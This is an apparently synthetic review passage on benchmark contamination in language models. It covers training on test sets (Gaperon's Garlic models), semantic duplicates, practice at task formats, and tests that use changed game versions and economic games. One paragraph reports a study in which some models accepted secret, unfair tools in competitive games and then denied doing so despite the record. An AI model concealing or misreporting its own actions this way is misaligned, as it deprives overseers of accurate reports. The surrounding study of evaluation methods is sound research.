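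Paraphrasing hardly changed the effect in LeakScale but eliminated the gains on MATH, probably because the models had to remember different things. Singh's paraphrases kept the unique key and the answer, so a short association was enough, while the models trained on MATH had to continue a long text whose opening had changed. A paraphrased test can therefore expose memorised wording and still miss a memorised fact. Such a fact would be counted as ability in Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and paraphrased questions.

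A researcher could use the same design to measure how often a model cooperates in a game, by training one adapter on text that includes material about the game and another on text that doesn't. Singh measured only accuracy, so the results do not show how training on texts about the prisoner's dilemma would change how a model plays it.

### Gaperon: training on whole test sets

The most blatant form of contamination is training a full-sized model directly on test sets. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *Gaperon*. Their group at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, built French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They also released versions called Garlic, whose last stage of training mixed ordinary data with the test sets of the benchmarks used to evaluate the models.

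The gains rose steeply with model size. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions in English, the Garlic version beat the cleaner Pepper version by 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.4 points at 8 billion and 15.0 points at 24 billion. Size may not be the only reason, because the amount of training text also differed across the three sizes. The comparison is also imperfect because Pepper's last training stage used a different mix of data, and Pepper had already trained on the practice questions that accompany some of the tests.

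Even so, the leak helped less than one might expect. Test material had to make up 16% of the last stage before the 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. At 75%, after hundreds of passes through the test sets, the model still got some answers wrong. Godey and colleagues suggest that the other data in the mix prevented complete memorisation, but they did not test this. Above 75%, the model did little more than memorise, and its score collapsed if a question's format differed even slightly from the one used in training.

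The contaminated models also did better on some tests that the researchers had kept out of training. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 39.4% to 56.3% when test material made up 16% of the mix. On three other held-out tests it gained much less or stayed about level. A new test might therefore not have exposed the contamination. However, the model's writing got worse. As the share of test material rose to 50%, another language model, acting as judge, rated the writing about half a point lower on each of coherence, style and originality.

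### Similar items that are not copies

The improvement on CareQA raises the question of how far the benefit of a leak can spread. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They count an item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on these duplicates "soft contamination". It includes the paraphrases in the taxonomy's direct type, as well as more general problems that the same method solves.

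They first looked for such items in the data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. They searched all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, then had another language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The filters that vendors describe in their reports caught very few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

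The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a test, then tested it on both halves. The clearest result came from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether it had trained on exact copies or semantic duplicates. Training on texts that were merely similar in topic made little difference. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, but this is only weak evidence that the model had learned something specific to MuSR, because its accuracy on those puzzles was near chance throughout. Some of the gain may also have come from imitating Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that had written the reasoning in the training answers.

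The other tests gave different patterns. Training on semantic duplicates of half the MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 points on the other. It also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which looks more like a general improvement in programming. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, exact copies helped but semantic duplicates did not, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic by mistake, which makes that result hard to interpret.

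Those experiments used high concentrations of duplicates, so the researchers also tested one closer to what they had found in real data. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other MuSR puzzles was higher than after clean training, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and by 9.9 points for Qwen3.

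Four duplicates per puzzle was realistic, but because every puzzle in the practised half had four, the duplicates made up 5% of all the examples. In Olmo 3, the difference appeared late and was partly due to the cleanly trained model getting worse. Still, models from two developers gained about the same amount on puzzles that had not leaked. If several vendors' data contain many items of one kind, their models could all do well on a new test of that kind.

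A model can also learn the form of a test from leaked items. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models and included test items in the training data of only one model in each pair. On one task, the clean models scored close to 0%, while the contaminated models scored above 50% even on items left out of their training.

### Practice at a type of task

Practice at a type of task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, distorts comparisons between older and newer models as well as between model families. The researchers tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and modelled each one's accuracy as

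accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level below which models score no better than chance, r is the chance score, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises with computing power. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the difference in accuracy between a newer model and an older one pretrained with the same computing power. θ was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

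The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. The older models gained much more from this training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material.

Leaked questions could in principle explain the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of the tests. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a cloze format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The questions and answers were the same,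 so memorised content would have helped in both formats. When the researchers put MMLU's questions in cloze format, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1. An MMLU score evidently combines knowledge with skill at multiple-choice questions, and vendors had trained their models for that skill to different degrees.

The researchers also ran a controlled test of this explanation, in which they gave some practice to a copy of each older model. The practised copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between new and old models. The difference disappeared after both groups received equal practice. This shows that practice can produce such a gap, but not how much practice any particular vendor had given its model.

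Several vendors use practices that may cause the problem. The developers of Qwen and Olmo added question-and-answer material to pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by its effect on test scores. Recent models from these vendors would share the advantage if they were used together in a panel.

### Correcting an inflated score

Controlled exposure can also help a vendor correct its own results. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vendors add some test items to the training data, each a known number of times. Because the vendor knows which items it added, it can use them to learn what memorisation looks like in that model and estimate which of the remaining items the model has memorised.

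Leaving out the memorised items is enough if the leak was random. If harder items leaked more often, the remaining ones are too easy and the corrected score is still too high. Wei and colleagues therefore also estimate whether a clean model would have answered each item correctly:

corrected score = average over items of [m × g + (1 − m) × y]

Here m is the probability that the item leaked, g is the probability that a clean model would answer it correctly, and y is 1 if the tested model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The formula relies on g when the item almost certainly leaked and on y when it almost certainly did not.

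The researchers tried this on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, where the clean twin provides the true score. In simulated tests of 500 items with 30% leaked, the combined formula gave the most accurate correction in many conditions. About ten added items were enough to calibrate m, but estimating g took far more data. The estimates of m were little better than chance for items that appeared only once in training, and almost perfect for those that appeared 64 times or more. An outside evaluator cannot apply the method to a finished model, because the vendor has to add the items before or during training.

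## Tests with familiar games and changed versions of them

An outside evaluator cannot change a vendor's training data but can change the test. Published games suit this approach because fans post walkthroughs, scripts and maps for them, and because an evaluator can often rebuild a game with a new level or rule. The evaluator compares a model's play on the well-known, or canonical, version of a game with its play on a version changed so that recall and reasoning lead to different results.

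### Asking, disguising and changing the rules

The easiest test is to ask the model, outside the game, for a detail such as the code to a padlock in an escape-room game. A correct four-digit code is good evidence that the model saw the game in pretraining, because it could not work the code out from the question, but a wrong answer does not rule this out.

Another test keeps a game's rules but changes its names, pictures, wording or layout. A player who reasons from the rules should do about as well as before, while one who relies on remembered text loses the cues for recalling it. *AI GameStore* (2026) goes further and rebuilds popular games from descriptions, so a player who knows the original doesn't automatically know the new layouts, controls or levels. People spent about 30 minutes refining each accepted game, so the method takes fairly little human time. Its developers acknowledge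 that no such test can exclude all transfer from related games. A model may also still recognise a disguised game from its rules, as models did with tic-tac-toe.

Remembered knowledge becomes a handicap when an evaluator changes the rules of a game or a fact that the solution depends on. Suppose a key lies under a rug upstairs in the standard version of an adventure game, and the evaluator moves it to a table by the front door. A player who follows a remembered walkthrough goes upstairs to look for the key, while one who reads the description of the hall picks it up at once.

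### Images and scripts in lmgame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench* tested 13 models from six vendors on six published games and checked two of the games for recall. The researchers excluded Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) from these checks because those games have so many possible positions that overlap with training data should be negligible. However, a large number of positions doesn't rule out remembered strategy. Guides to 2048, for example, advise players to keep the largest tile in a corner, which helps in almost any position. One of the study's prompts included this advice. Giving it to every model is a sensible way to keep differences in training data from affecting scores.

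For Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models, 15 times each, to restore the order. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is roughly what chance would give, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.46, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.45 and its o4-mini scored 0.32. Two Claude models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.10 or less. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher overall, with a correlation of 0.71. This correlation was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that visual recall was not a major factor, but with only six models, a real link could easily fail to reach significance. Models may also be able to order the frames without recalling the level, since the scenery gives some idea of how far Mario has travelled.

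They also asked five models to describe the level in words, and used a program to score how similar in meaning each description was to the one on a fan wiki. The description by o3 scored 0.75. The wiki's descriptions of the first and second levels scored 0.84 against each other, so the researchers concluded that the models had not memorised the layout. The measure seems poorly suited to the question, because all five models' descriptions of the second level were closer to the wiki's description of the first level than their descriptions of the first level were.

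Models showed the clearest signs of recall on Ace Attorney. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then compared the results with the real scripts. The two real scripts had a similarity of 0.60, so a much higher figure suggests knowledge of a particular case. The model o3 reached 0.86 on the first case and 0.90 on the second. Across the 11 models, those that matched the scripts more closely also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

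The table shows the ten of these models that also appear in the study's main results. The scores in the last column come from runs with a "harness", extra software that describes the screen in text and keeps notes on earlier moves.

| Model | Similarity to the scripts, two cases added | Score in the recall analysis | Score in the main results, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.77 | 23 | 16 |
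| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.66 | 6 | 2 |
| o1 | 1.65 | 26 | 16 |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.61 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.57 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.54 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 1.21 | 1 | 4 |

Knowing the script was evidently not enough to play well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third in similarity but scored 6, while o1 had almost the same similarity and scored 26. A model's vendor was also a poor predictor of what it could recall. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, but their similarity values are at opposite ends of the range.

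To remove the effect of recall, the researchers made four changes at once. They told the models to forget what they knew about the game. They required the models to give a cause, a piece of evidence and an effect for every action, and asked them to judge whether they were acting from memory. They also replaced names with neutral labels such as "Lawyer 1" and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions.

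After these changes, the correlation between similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62, and *lmgame-Bench* describes the link as having disappeared. Both figures appear to come from six models. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so 0.62 is not significant but is still compatible with a substantial link. The paper also reports that the new ranking matched the quality of each model's reasoning as judged by o3, but o3 was one of the players. Because the four changes were made together, the result does not show whether the disguise or the demand for explicit reasoning accounts for the lower correlation.

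It is also hard to tell how much the changes affected individual scores. If the main results include the changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 20 points to 7, and the model had the second-highest similarity to the scripts. The same four models led in both sets of scores, while Grok 3 mini fell from fifth place to joint last. But the two sets may differ for other reasons, and the main results for Ace Attorney come from a single run per model.

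Scores and rankings also changed for reasons unrelated to recall. Without the harness, 60% of runs by models that can read images beat random play, compared with 86.7% of runs with it. In Candy Crush, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by 177 points to 106 without the harness, but o3 led by 647 to 416 with it. The harness did not change what either model had read in pretraining, so a changed ranking does not by itself show that contamination is gone.

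### Knowing a game and playing it

*FlashAdventure* (2025) tested agents, programs in which a language model chooses mouse clicks and key presses, on 34 browser adventure games, all with walkthroughs. To check for contamination, the researchers took one game from each of five genres and asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o ten questions about particular situations. These included what the code for a padlock was and what the player should do on reaching the main street in a Sherlock Holmes mystery.

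Claude answered none correctly, and the researchers found no sign of contamination. GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three questions, which the researchers classed as contamination and hallucination. Asked about the main street, it described a boy and a newspaper that the player could obtain, but it suggested buying the paper from a shop, when the player has to get it by talking to the boy. Such answers are weaker evidence of exposure than a correct padlock code would have been, because a model could easily guess that a Sherlock Holmes story includes a newspaper boy.

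GPT-4o nevertheless played slightly worse, reaching 4.6% of the games' milestones while Claude reached 6.6%. Both models used the same agent software and the same separate program for locating items on the screen, and neither finished a game. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, meaning that a model can state a fact about a game and still fail to act on it.

The researchers' detailed marks seem to give only weak evidence of a gap between what a model knows and what it does. For each question, the researchers also recorded whether the model acted correctly when that situation came up in play. GPT-4o acted correctly in two of the three situations it partly knew about, and so did Claude, which had known nothing about them. Claude also acted correctly in two other situations after failing the questions about them. Partial knowledge made no visible difference, and the evidence that GPT-4o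 knew something and failed to use it comes from one scene in an escape-room game.

A gap is still plausible, because using a remembered fact takes several steps. To use a padlock code, an agent has to see the padlock, connect it with the game in its training data, recall the code and click the right digits. If any step fails, the knowledge does not show in the results. Models from different vendors can therefore get different results on a game that was in all of their training data, because they may differ in how much they recall, how readily they guess, or how well they use a screen. GPT-4o failed so often to locate items on the screen that the researchers did not use it for that task. When Claude located the items itself, its share of milestones rose from 6.6% to 10.6%. This change of software made twice as much difference as the change of vendor.

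The researchers also measured how much complete knowledge would help by giving Claude hints from a walkthrough whenever it stopped making progress. In the Sherlock Holmes mystery, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and every milestone within 758 turns with them. In Computer Office Escape, which requires recognising complex patterns, it did not reach the first milestone even with hints. The same model could therefore benefit greatly from exposure to one game and not at all from exposure to another.

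A low score is poor evidence that a model has not read about a game. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977, and they completed about 10% of it on average. The researchers could not rule out that the models had read walkthroughs, but took the poor results as a sign of little or no contamination. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text adventures, gives a reason to doubt this inference. When a sword glowed blue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned a grue, a monster from Zork, before the game had introduced one, and added that a lantern should protect against grues in dark areas. The model had clearly absorbed something about Zork, which a low score would not have revealed.

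Some evaluators look for games that are not covered in models' training data. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions and mechanics and little documentation. Leading models answered questions about official games such as Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but correctly answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress in the fan-made games. An agent with a memory and a planning system played both fan-made games and did not obtain its first Pokémon in either.

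Lack of knowledge may not be the main reason for that failure. Ashok and colleagues also set 500 short tasks in ten commercial games, including Pokémon Red, and every model completed fewer than half. In the failures they reviewed, the best model often misjudged positions on the screen or acted at the wrong moment. They then let an agent explore the games and write its own guides. The guides raised task completion by 22% in some games and lowered it by 30% in the worst case, so additional knowledge did not reliably help.

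### Models' reports of what they know

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to describe the two games in their study of whether models accept secret, unfair advantages. Liar's Bar is a bluffing card game in which a player caught lying risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Zeng and Rudzicz asked for details such as the contents of the deck, or how long a player stays frozen after another player "zaps" them, and told the models to admit uncertainty and not to make up rules.

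All eight open-weight models reported no familiarity with either Liar's Bar or Cleanup. The researchers reached the other four models through vendors' interfaces. On Liar's Bar, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 reported no knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed uncertainty about the rules, and GPT-4.1 described an incompatible party game with cards for coloured drinks. On Cleanup, all four described the version from published research, which differs from the study's text version. DeepSeek-R1 reported about 90% confidence that a zapped player stays frozen for 25 steps, but the published version uses 50 and the study's version uses 5.

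These answers make it unlikely that the models had memorised the study's exact set-up, but related material could still have influenced them. The training data of the four models that described the published version of Cleanup may also have included the lesson that players do better if someone keeps the river clean, which applies to the text version too. Zeng and Rudzicz present the answers only as a record of stated familiarity.

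A model's denial that its training data included some material is weak evidence, because the model has no list of its training documents to consult. It generates the denial in the same way as any other answer, and an instruction not to guess makes a denial more likely whatever its training data contained. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) shows how misleading such denials can be. Three models were asked to recall published survey figures and allowed to answer "unknown", and they declined in all 180 attempts.

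The researchers then removed that option and asked for a best recollection. Two of the models complied, with average errors of 7.11 and 7.27 points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 under a neutral prompt that did not ask for recall. Asking for recall reduced both models' errors, one of them by 18%, although both had answered that they could not recall the figures. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of retrieval, which they cannot rule out.

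Models can also give false reports about what they have just done. Zeng and Rudzicz found that some newer models denied having accepted a secret tool, although the record showed that they had. Those models may have had something to hide, which is less likely when a model is asked whether it knows a card game.

Claims of familiarity also need checking, since GPT-4.1 described the wrong game. An evaluator can learn more by asking for specific details and comparing them with the published rules than by asking whether the game is familiar. Including a made-up game shows how readily the model produces false claims of familiarity.

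### Working out rules from records of play

Another approach is to show a model a record of play and test whether it can identify the rules. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) used nine simple games from a public research collection. Each record showed the player's actions and up to ten successive states of a game as grids of text characters. The model had to match the record to one of a set of game descriptions.

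With descriptions written by a human expert, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it had to write the descriptions itself from the games' names alone, its accuracy fell to about 45%. The matching task was the same in both conditions, so the drop came from the quality of the descriptions. The model's knowledge of these games was incomplete, even though their rules are public. Its accuracy was still above the 11% expected from guessing among nine games, which may be due to what it had read about the games or to what their names suggest.

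In a second task, models had to write a game's rules in a formal language. The researchers first gave them only the grids, then added help in stages, including the language's grammar and then the game's name and description. Models wrote the rules either directly or after drafting a map of causes and effects. In blind comparisons, language models acting as judges preferred the version based on a map up to 81% of the time. The judges only chose the better of two attempts, so this figure does not show how often the rules were correct.

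Leaving out a game's name makes recall harder, but a model might still recognise the game from its grid and reproduce the published rules. Changing a rule before recording the play would distinguish inference from recall, because a model relying on recall would report the old rule instead of the new one. Jiwatode and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on known games but failed on variations of their rules.

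### When the changed version is harder

A model may do worse on a changed version simply because that version is harder. Suppose its true ability on the canonical version is A, exposure adds b to its score there, and the changed version removes that benefit but is harder by d points. The two scores are A + b and A − d, so

fall in score = b + d

The evaluator observes only the sum. If the changed version is easier, d is negative and can hide a real effect of exposure.

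As a control, the evaluator can estimate d by dividing people who have seen neither version into two groups and giving one group the original and the other the changed version. If a model's score falls by 30 points on the changed version and the people given that version score 10 points lower than the other group, exposure would account for about 20 points of the model's drop. This assumes that the change is equally hard for people and models, which can easily be false. Most people would find the number version of tic-tac-toe harder than the original, but it made little difference to the models. A model whose training data end before the game was published would be a closer comparison than people, provided its general ability is similar.

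Human results also show whether a game is reasonable. *Playing With AI* had none, and acknowledges that it therefore could not tell whether 10% of Zork is a failure. In *FlashAdventure*, 13 people succeeded in 97.1% of their games with no step limit, but in only 51% under the agents' limit of 1,000 steps. The limit, rather than ignorance of the games, may therefore explain part of the agents' failure.

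For simple puzzles, a computer can calculate the shortest solution to each version, and the evaluator can keep only pairs whose shortest solutions are the same length. This controls for the difficulty of the puzzle but not for the effort of following unfamiliar wording. To measure that effort separately, the evaluator can make four versions that combine old or new wording with old or new rules. If scores fall when only the wording changes, the new wording may be confusing, or it may lack a cue that helped the model recall the original puzzle. If scores fall only when the rules change, unfamiliar words are not the reason, though the new rules may still be harder.

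The evaluator can also supply the missing knowledge. If every model receives the rules and a short strategy guide for both versions, remembered guides should matter less, provided the model can follow the new one. A gap that then closes was probably due to knowledge, while one that remains suggests difficulty or old habits that override the instructions. The hints in *FlashAdventure* show how this could work. They helped Claude in the Sherlock Holmes mystery but not in Computer Office Escape.

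The same problem arises outside games. *EsoLang-Bench* sets tasks in rare programming languages, in which a model has probably read few solutions. But some of these languages are deliberately awkward to write, so a low score could reflect the difficulty of the language as much as the model's lack of practice. A fairer comparison would add a language that is equally new to the model but as easy to write as a common one, such as Python with its keywords and symbols replaced.

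The type of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the size of the drop in its score, and examining it does not require two equally hard versions. A model that recalls the old version should make the particular error that version predicts, whereas extra difficulty should produce many kinds of errors. In the example of the moved key, the new version is easier for anyone who reads the description of the hall, so difficulty cannot explain why a model would walk past the key and search under the rug upstairs. The evaluator can count how often this happens and compare it with how often the model searches under the rug in a similar new game that never had a key there. The same method works on models from several vendors and in economics games with payoffs, where the evaluator records choices instead of scores.

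## Economic games played by language models

Many economic games have no correct choice, so researchers compare a model's choices with those people made in published experiments. Pretraining data also includes those experiments. Economists have run some of the games for decades, and textbooks, articles and lecture notes present the instructions, theory and human results together. For example, people asked to split 100 points with a stranger who can refuse the offer give about 40 on average. A model's offer of 40 may result from reasoning about the risk of refusal or from repeating the published average, and the offer is the same either way.

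Prior knowledge can also affect how people play. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of social simulations that use language models, cites a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely to reach the outcome that theory predicts. Researchers can recruit people who have never studied economics, but they cannot find a general-purpose language model that has had no exposure to it.

The same review measured how often models recognise an experiment. It collected 576 simulations from 350 papers, gave the available instructions to six recent models from six vendors, and asked the models to infer what each simulation was for. The models were right 65.2% of the time overall and about 95% for bargaining games. No model missed more than 7.1% of the bargaining games, so an evaluator could not have avoided recognition by switching vendor. Older models averaged 50.8% in a pilot of 39 papers,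 so the problem may be growing, although the two samples differ.

As with video games, a model may know a game and not use that knowledge in play. But in one of the review's experiments, making a theory harder to recognize changed the result. Social balance theory predicts that three people will tend to be all friends, or two friends with a common enemy. When agents saw everyone's relationships listed, 60.7% of groups of three were balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34.4% of the groups were balanced. Adding conversation while still listing the relationships had made almost no difference, so recognizing the theory probably mattered, but hiding the relationships may also have made balance harder to reach.

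In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) looked for a game that models had not memorised and chose the 11–20 game, published in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 takes no strategic thought, 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. People most often choose 17, three steps below 20. Seven of the eight models tested, from three vendors, mostly chose 19 or 20.

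Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a much better-known game that requires the same kind of thinking. The models could recite the rules of such classic games almost perfectly but could not produce those of the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain some of the earlier human-like results. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two games also differ in ways other than how well known they are.

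### The naming-game dispute

The naming game tests whether a group can agree on an arbitrary convention without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play it, with every agent in a population running on the same model. In each interaction, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention a wider population and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. Even so, a single letter became dominant in populations of all four models, which were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

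Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explained part of this. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and their populations settled on it. But a bias also developed in groups whose members had none at the start. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 56.3% in their third, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose partner had played the other letter each time, returned to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time.

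The researchers then tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always used a different letter. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the population switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first was that the simulation's code kept a name after a successful match, which made further matches on that name more likely whatever the model did. The second was that models may have already learned how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models from six vendors, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most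 models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the convergence.

On this view, the record of play would look the same whether agents developed a convention as people do or reproduced what they had read about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would first need a new theory of human behaviour worth testing with it.

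The models' answers are weaker evidence than they look, since a reader who had never heard of coordination games could have given some of them. The instructions state that matching earns 100 points, so such a reader could work out that a successful choice is worth repeating. The question about convergence also presupposes that the game converges. The answers show that the models could have drawn on the literature, but models playing from the payoffs alone could have given the same answers.

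Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defended the rule about keeping a matched name as a standard part of the game, and pointed out that it can hinder wider agreement because different pairs first settle on different names. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. Research on the naming game mostly concerns large populations, so the researchers took these answers as a sign that the models were not relying on that research. But the instructions describe exactly two players, so a model that knew the research well could have given the same answer.

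The reply's argument about the choice of letter is harder to dismiss. Knowing that a coordination game ends in agreement does not tell an agent which letter will win. Populations also responded to their own history. If their outcome had been fixed in advance, committed agents could not have changed it. Some Llama 3.1 populations switched from one agreed letter to another without any committed agents, although the models' own advice was to repeat whatever had worked.

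These results count against recall of a complete script, but agents could still have recalled a rule for single moves. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed these two rules, two ordinary agents who disagreed would swap letters, leaving the number using each letter unchanged. When an ordinary agent disagreed with a committed one, only the ordinary agent would switch, so the committed agent's letter would gain a user at every such meeting and eventually take over. A committed minority could therefore overturn a convention even if the agents had recalled both rules from pretraining.

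Those rules could not have produced the first agreement, because swapping never makes either camp larger. Agreement requires something else, such as uneven responses to mirror-image histories, which texts about coordination games are unlikely to describe. So the individual moves may depend heavily on pretraining, while the group's path depends on who meets whom. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that the original study was not designed to find out where the models' norms come from.

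### What a second vendor could settle

Testing Claude as well as Llama showed that convergence was not peculiar to Meta's training data or to one product, although the study's only evidence for this came from Claude. The models' different favourite letters also suggest that the preference for a particular letter does not come entirely from a source they all share.

Testing a second vendor's models could not settle whether the agents recalled how coordination games work. Material on these games is so common that any large web collection probably includes some. In the earlier calculation, c (the probability of a source that every vendor has) is therefore close to 1, and adding vendors would hardly help. The answers to Barrie and Törnberg's questions support this, since models from several vendors identified the type of game.

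Later studies used models from more vendors but did not solve this problem. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) found that populations of OpenAI's GPT-4o also reach consensus. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used models from Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba, and represented each agent by its model's probability of choosing each word after a given history. Simulating large groups this way takes little computation, but the probabilities still reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

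Group size can also affect how much the outcome depends on chance. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues in which a group's preference for one word grew stronger with group size. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) represents such a preference with simple agents. An agent that knows both names picks one of them with a fixed probability other than one half. The reply's point that nothing dictates the winning name is therefore more likely to hold for small groups than for large ones.

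Mixing vendors within one population does not provide independent repetitions. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which mixed models from seven families, the population converged on the stronger model's preferred name. An evaluator who saw only the final agreement would learn mostly about that model.

### Payoffs that separate recall from calculation

A more direct test changes the payoffs so that a player who relies on the remembered result loses points. In the prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The game requires

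T > R > P > S

and common values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the evaluator changes them so that R > T and S > P, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. A model that recalls the textbook advice to defect will now do worse than one that reads the payoffs.

This change detects only one of the lessons a model might have learned. A model that recalls the popular advice to cooperate will also cooperate here, and will appear to have calculated. The evaluator therefore has to consider which result a model is likely to remember, or use several changes that each make a different remembered answer wrong. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) avoids both by drawing new payoffs at random in each training step, so that a model cannot memorise the answers. After training, models gave nearly the same strategies when the researchers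 reordered the actions, added a constant to every payoff, or multiplied every payoff by a constant. Passing such checks is better evidence of calculation than a good result in a famous game.

Untrained models often fail economic games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and found that cooperation shifted. If a model's behaviour changes when an evaluator changes the payoffs, the model may therefore be reacting to the size of the numbers. The evaluator can measure that reaction by also testing a version with different numbers but the same incentives.

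A model's failure to react to a changed rule does not prove recall either. Gao and colleagues changed the 11–20 game so that a request for 20 also earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. People then chose 19 more often, but the choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. Neither model could recite the rules of the original game, so they may not have remembered any results from it, and may have ignored the new rule.

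### SILICA

The most extensive use of these comparisons is SILICA, a set of tests described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Bin Tareaf ran the tests on twelve open-weight models in August 2026. SILICA implements a test design proposed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) and adds games between groups of agents. The data cover 9,115 runs of five types of game: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, bargaining, the 11–20 game and the naming game.

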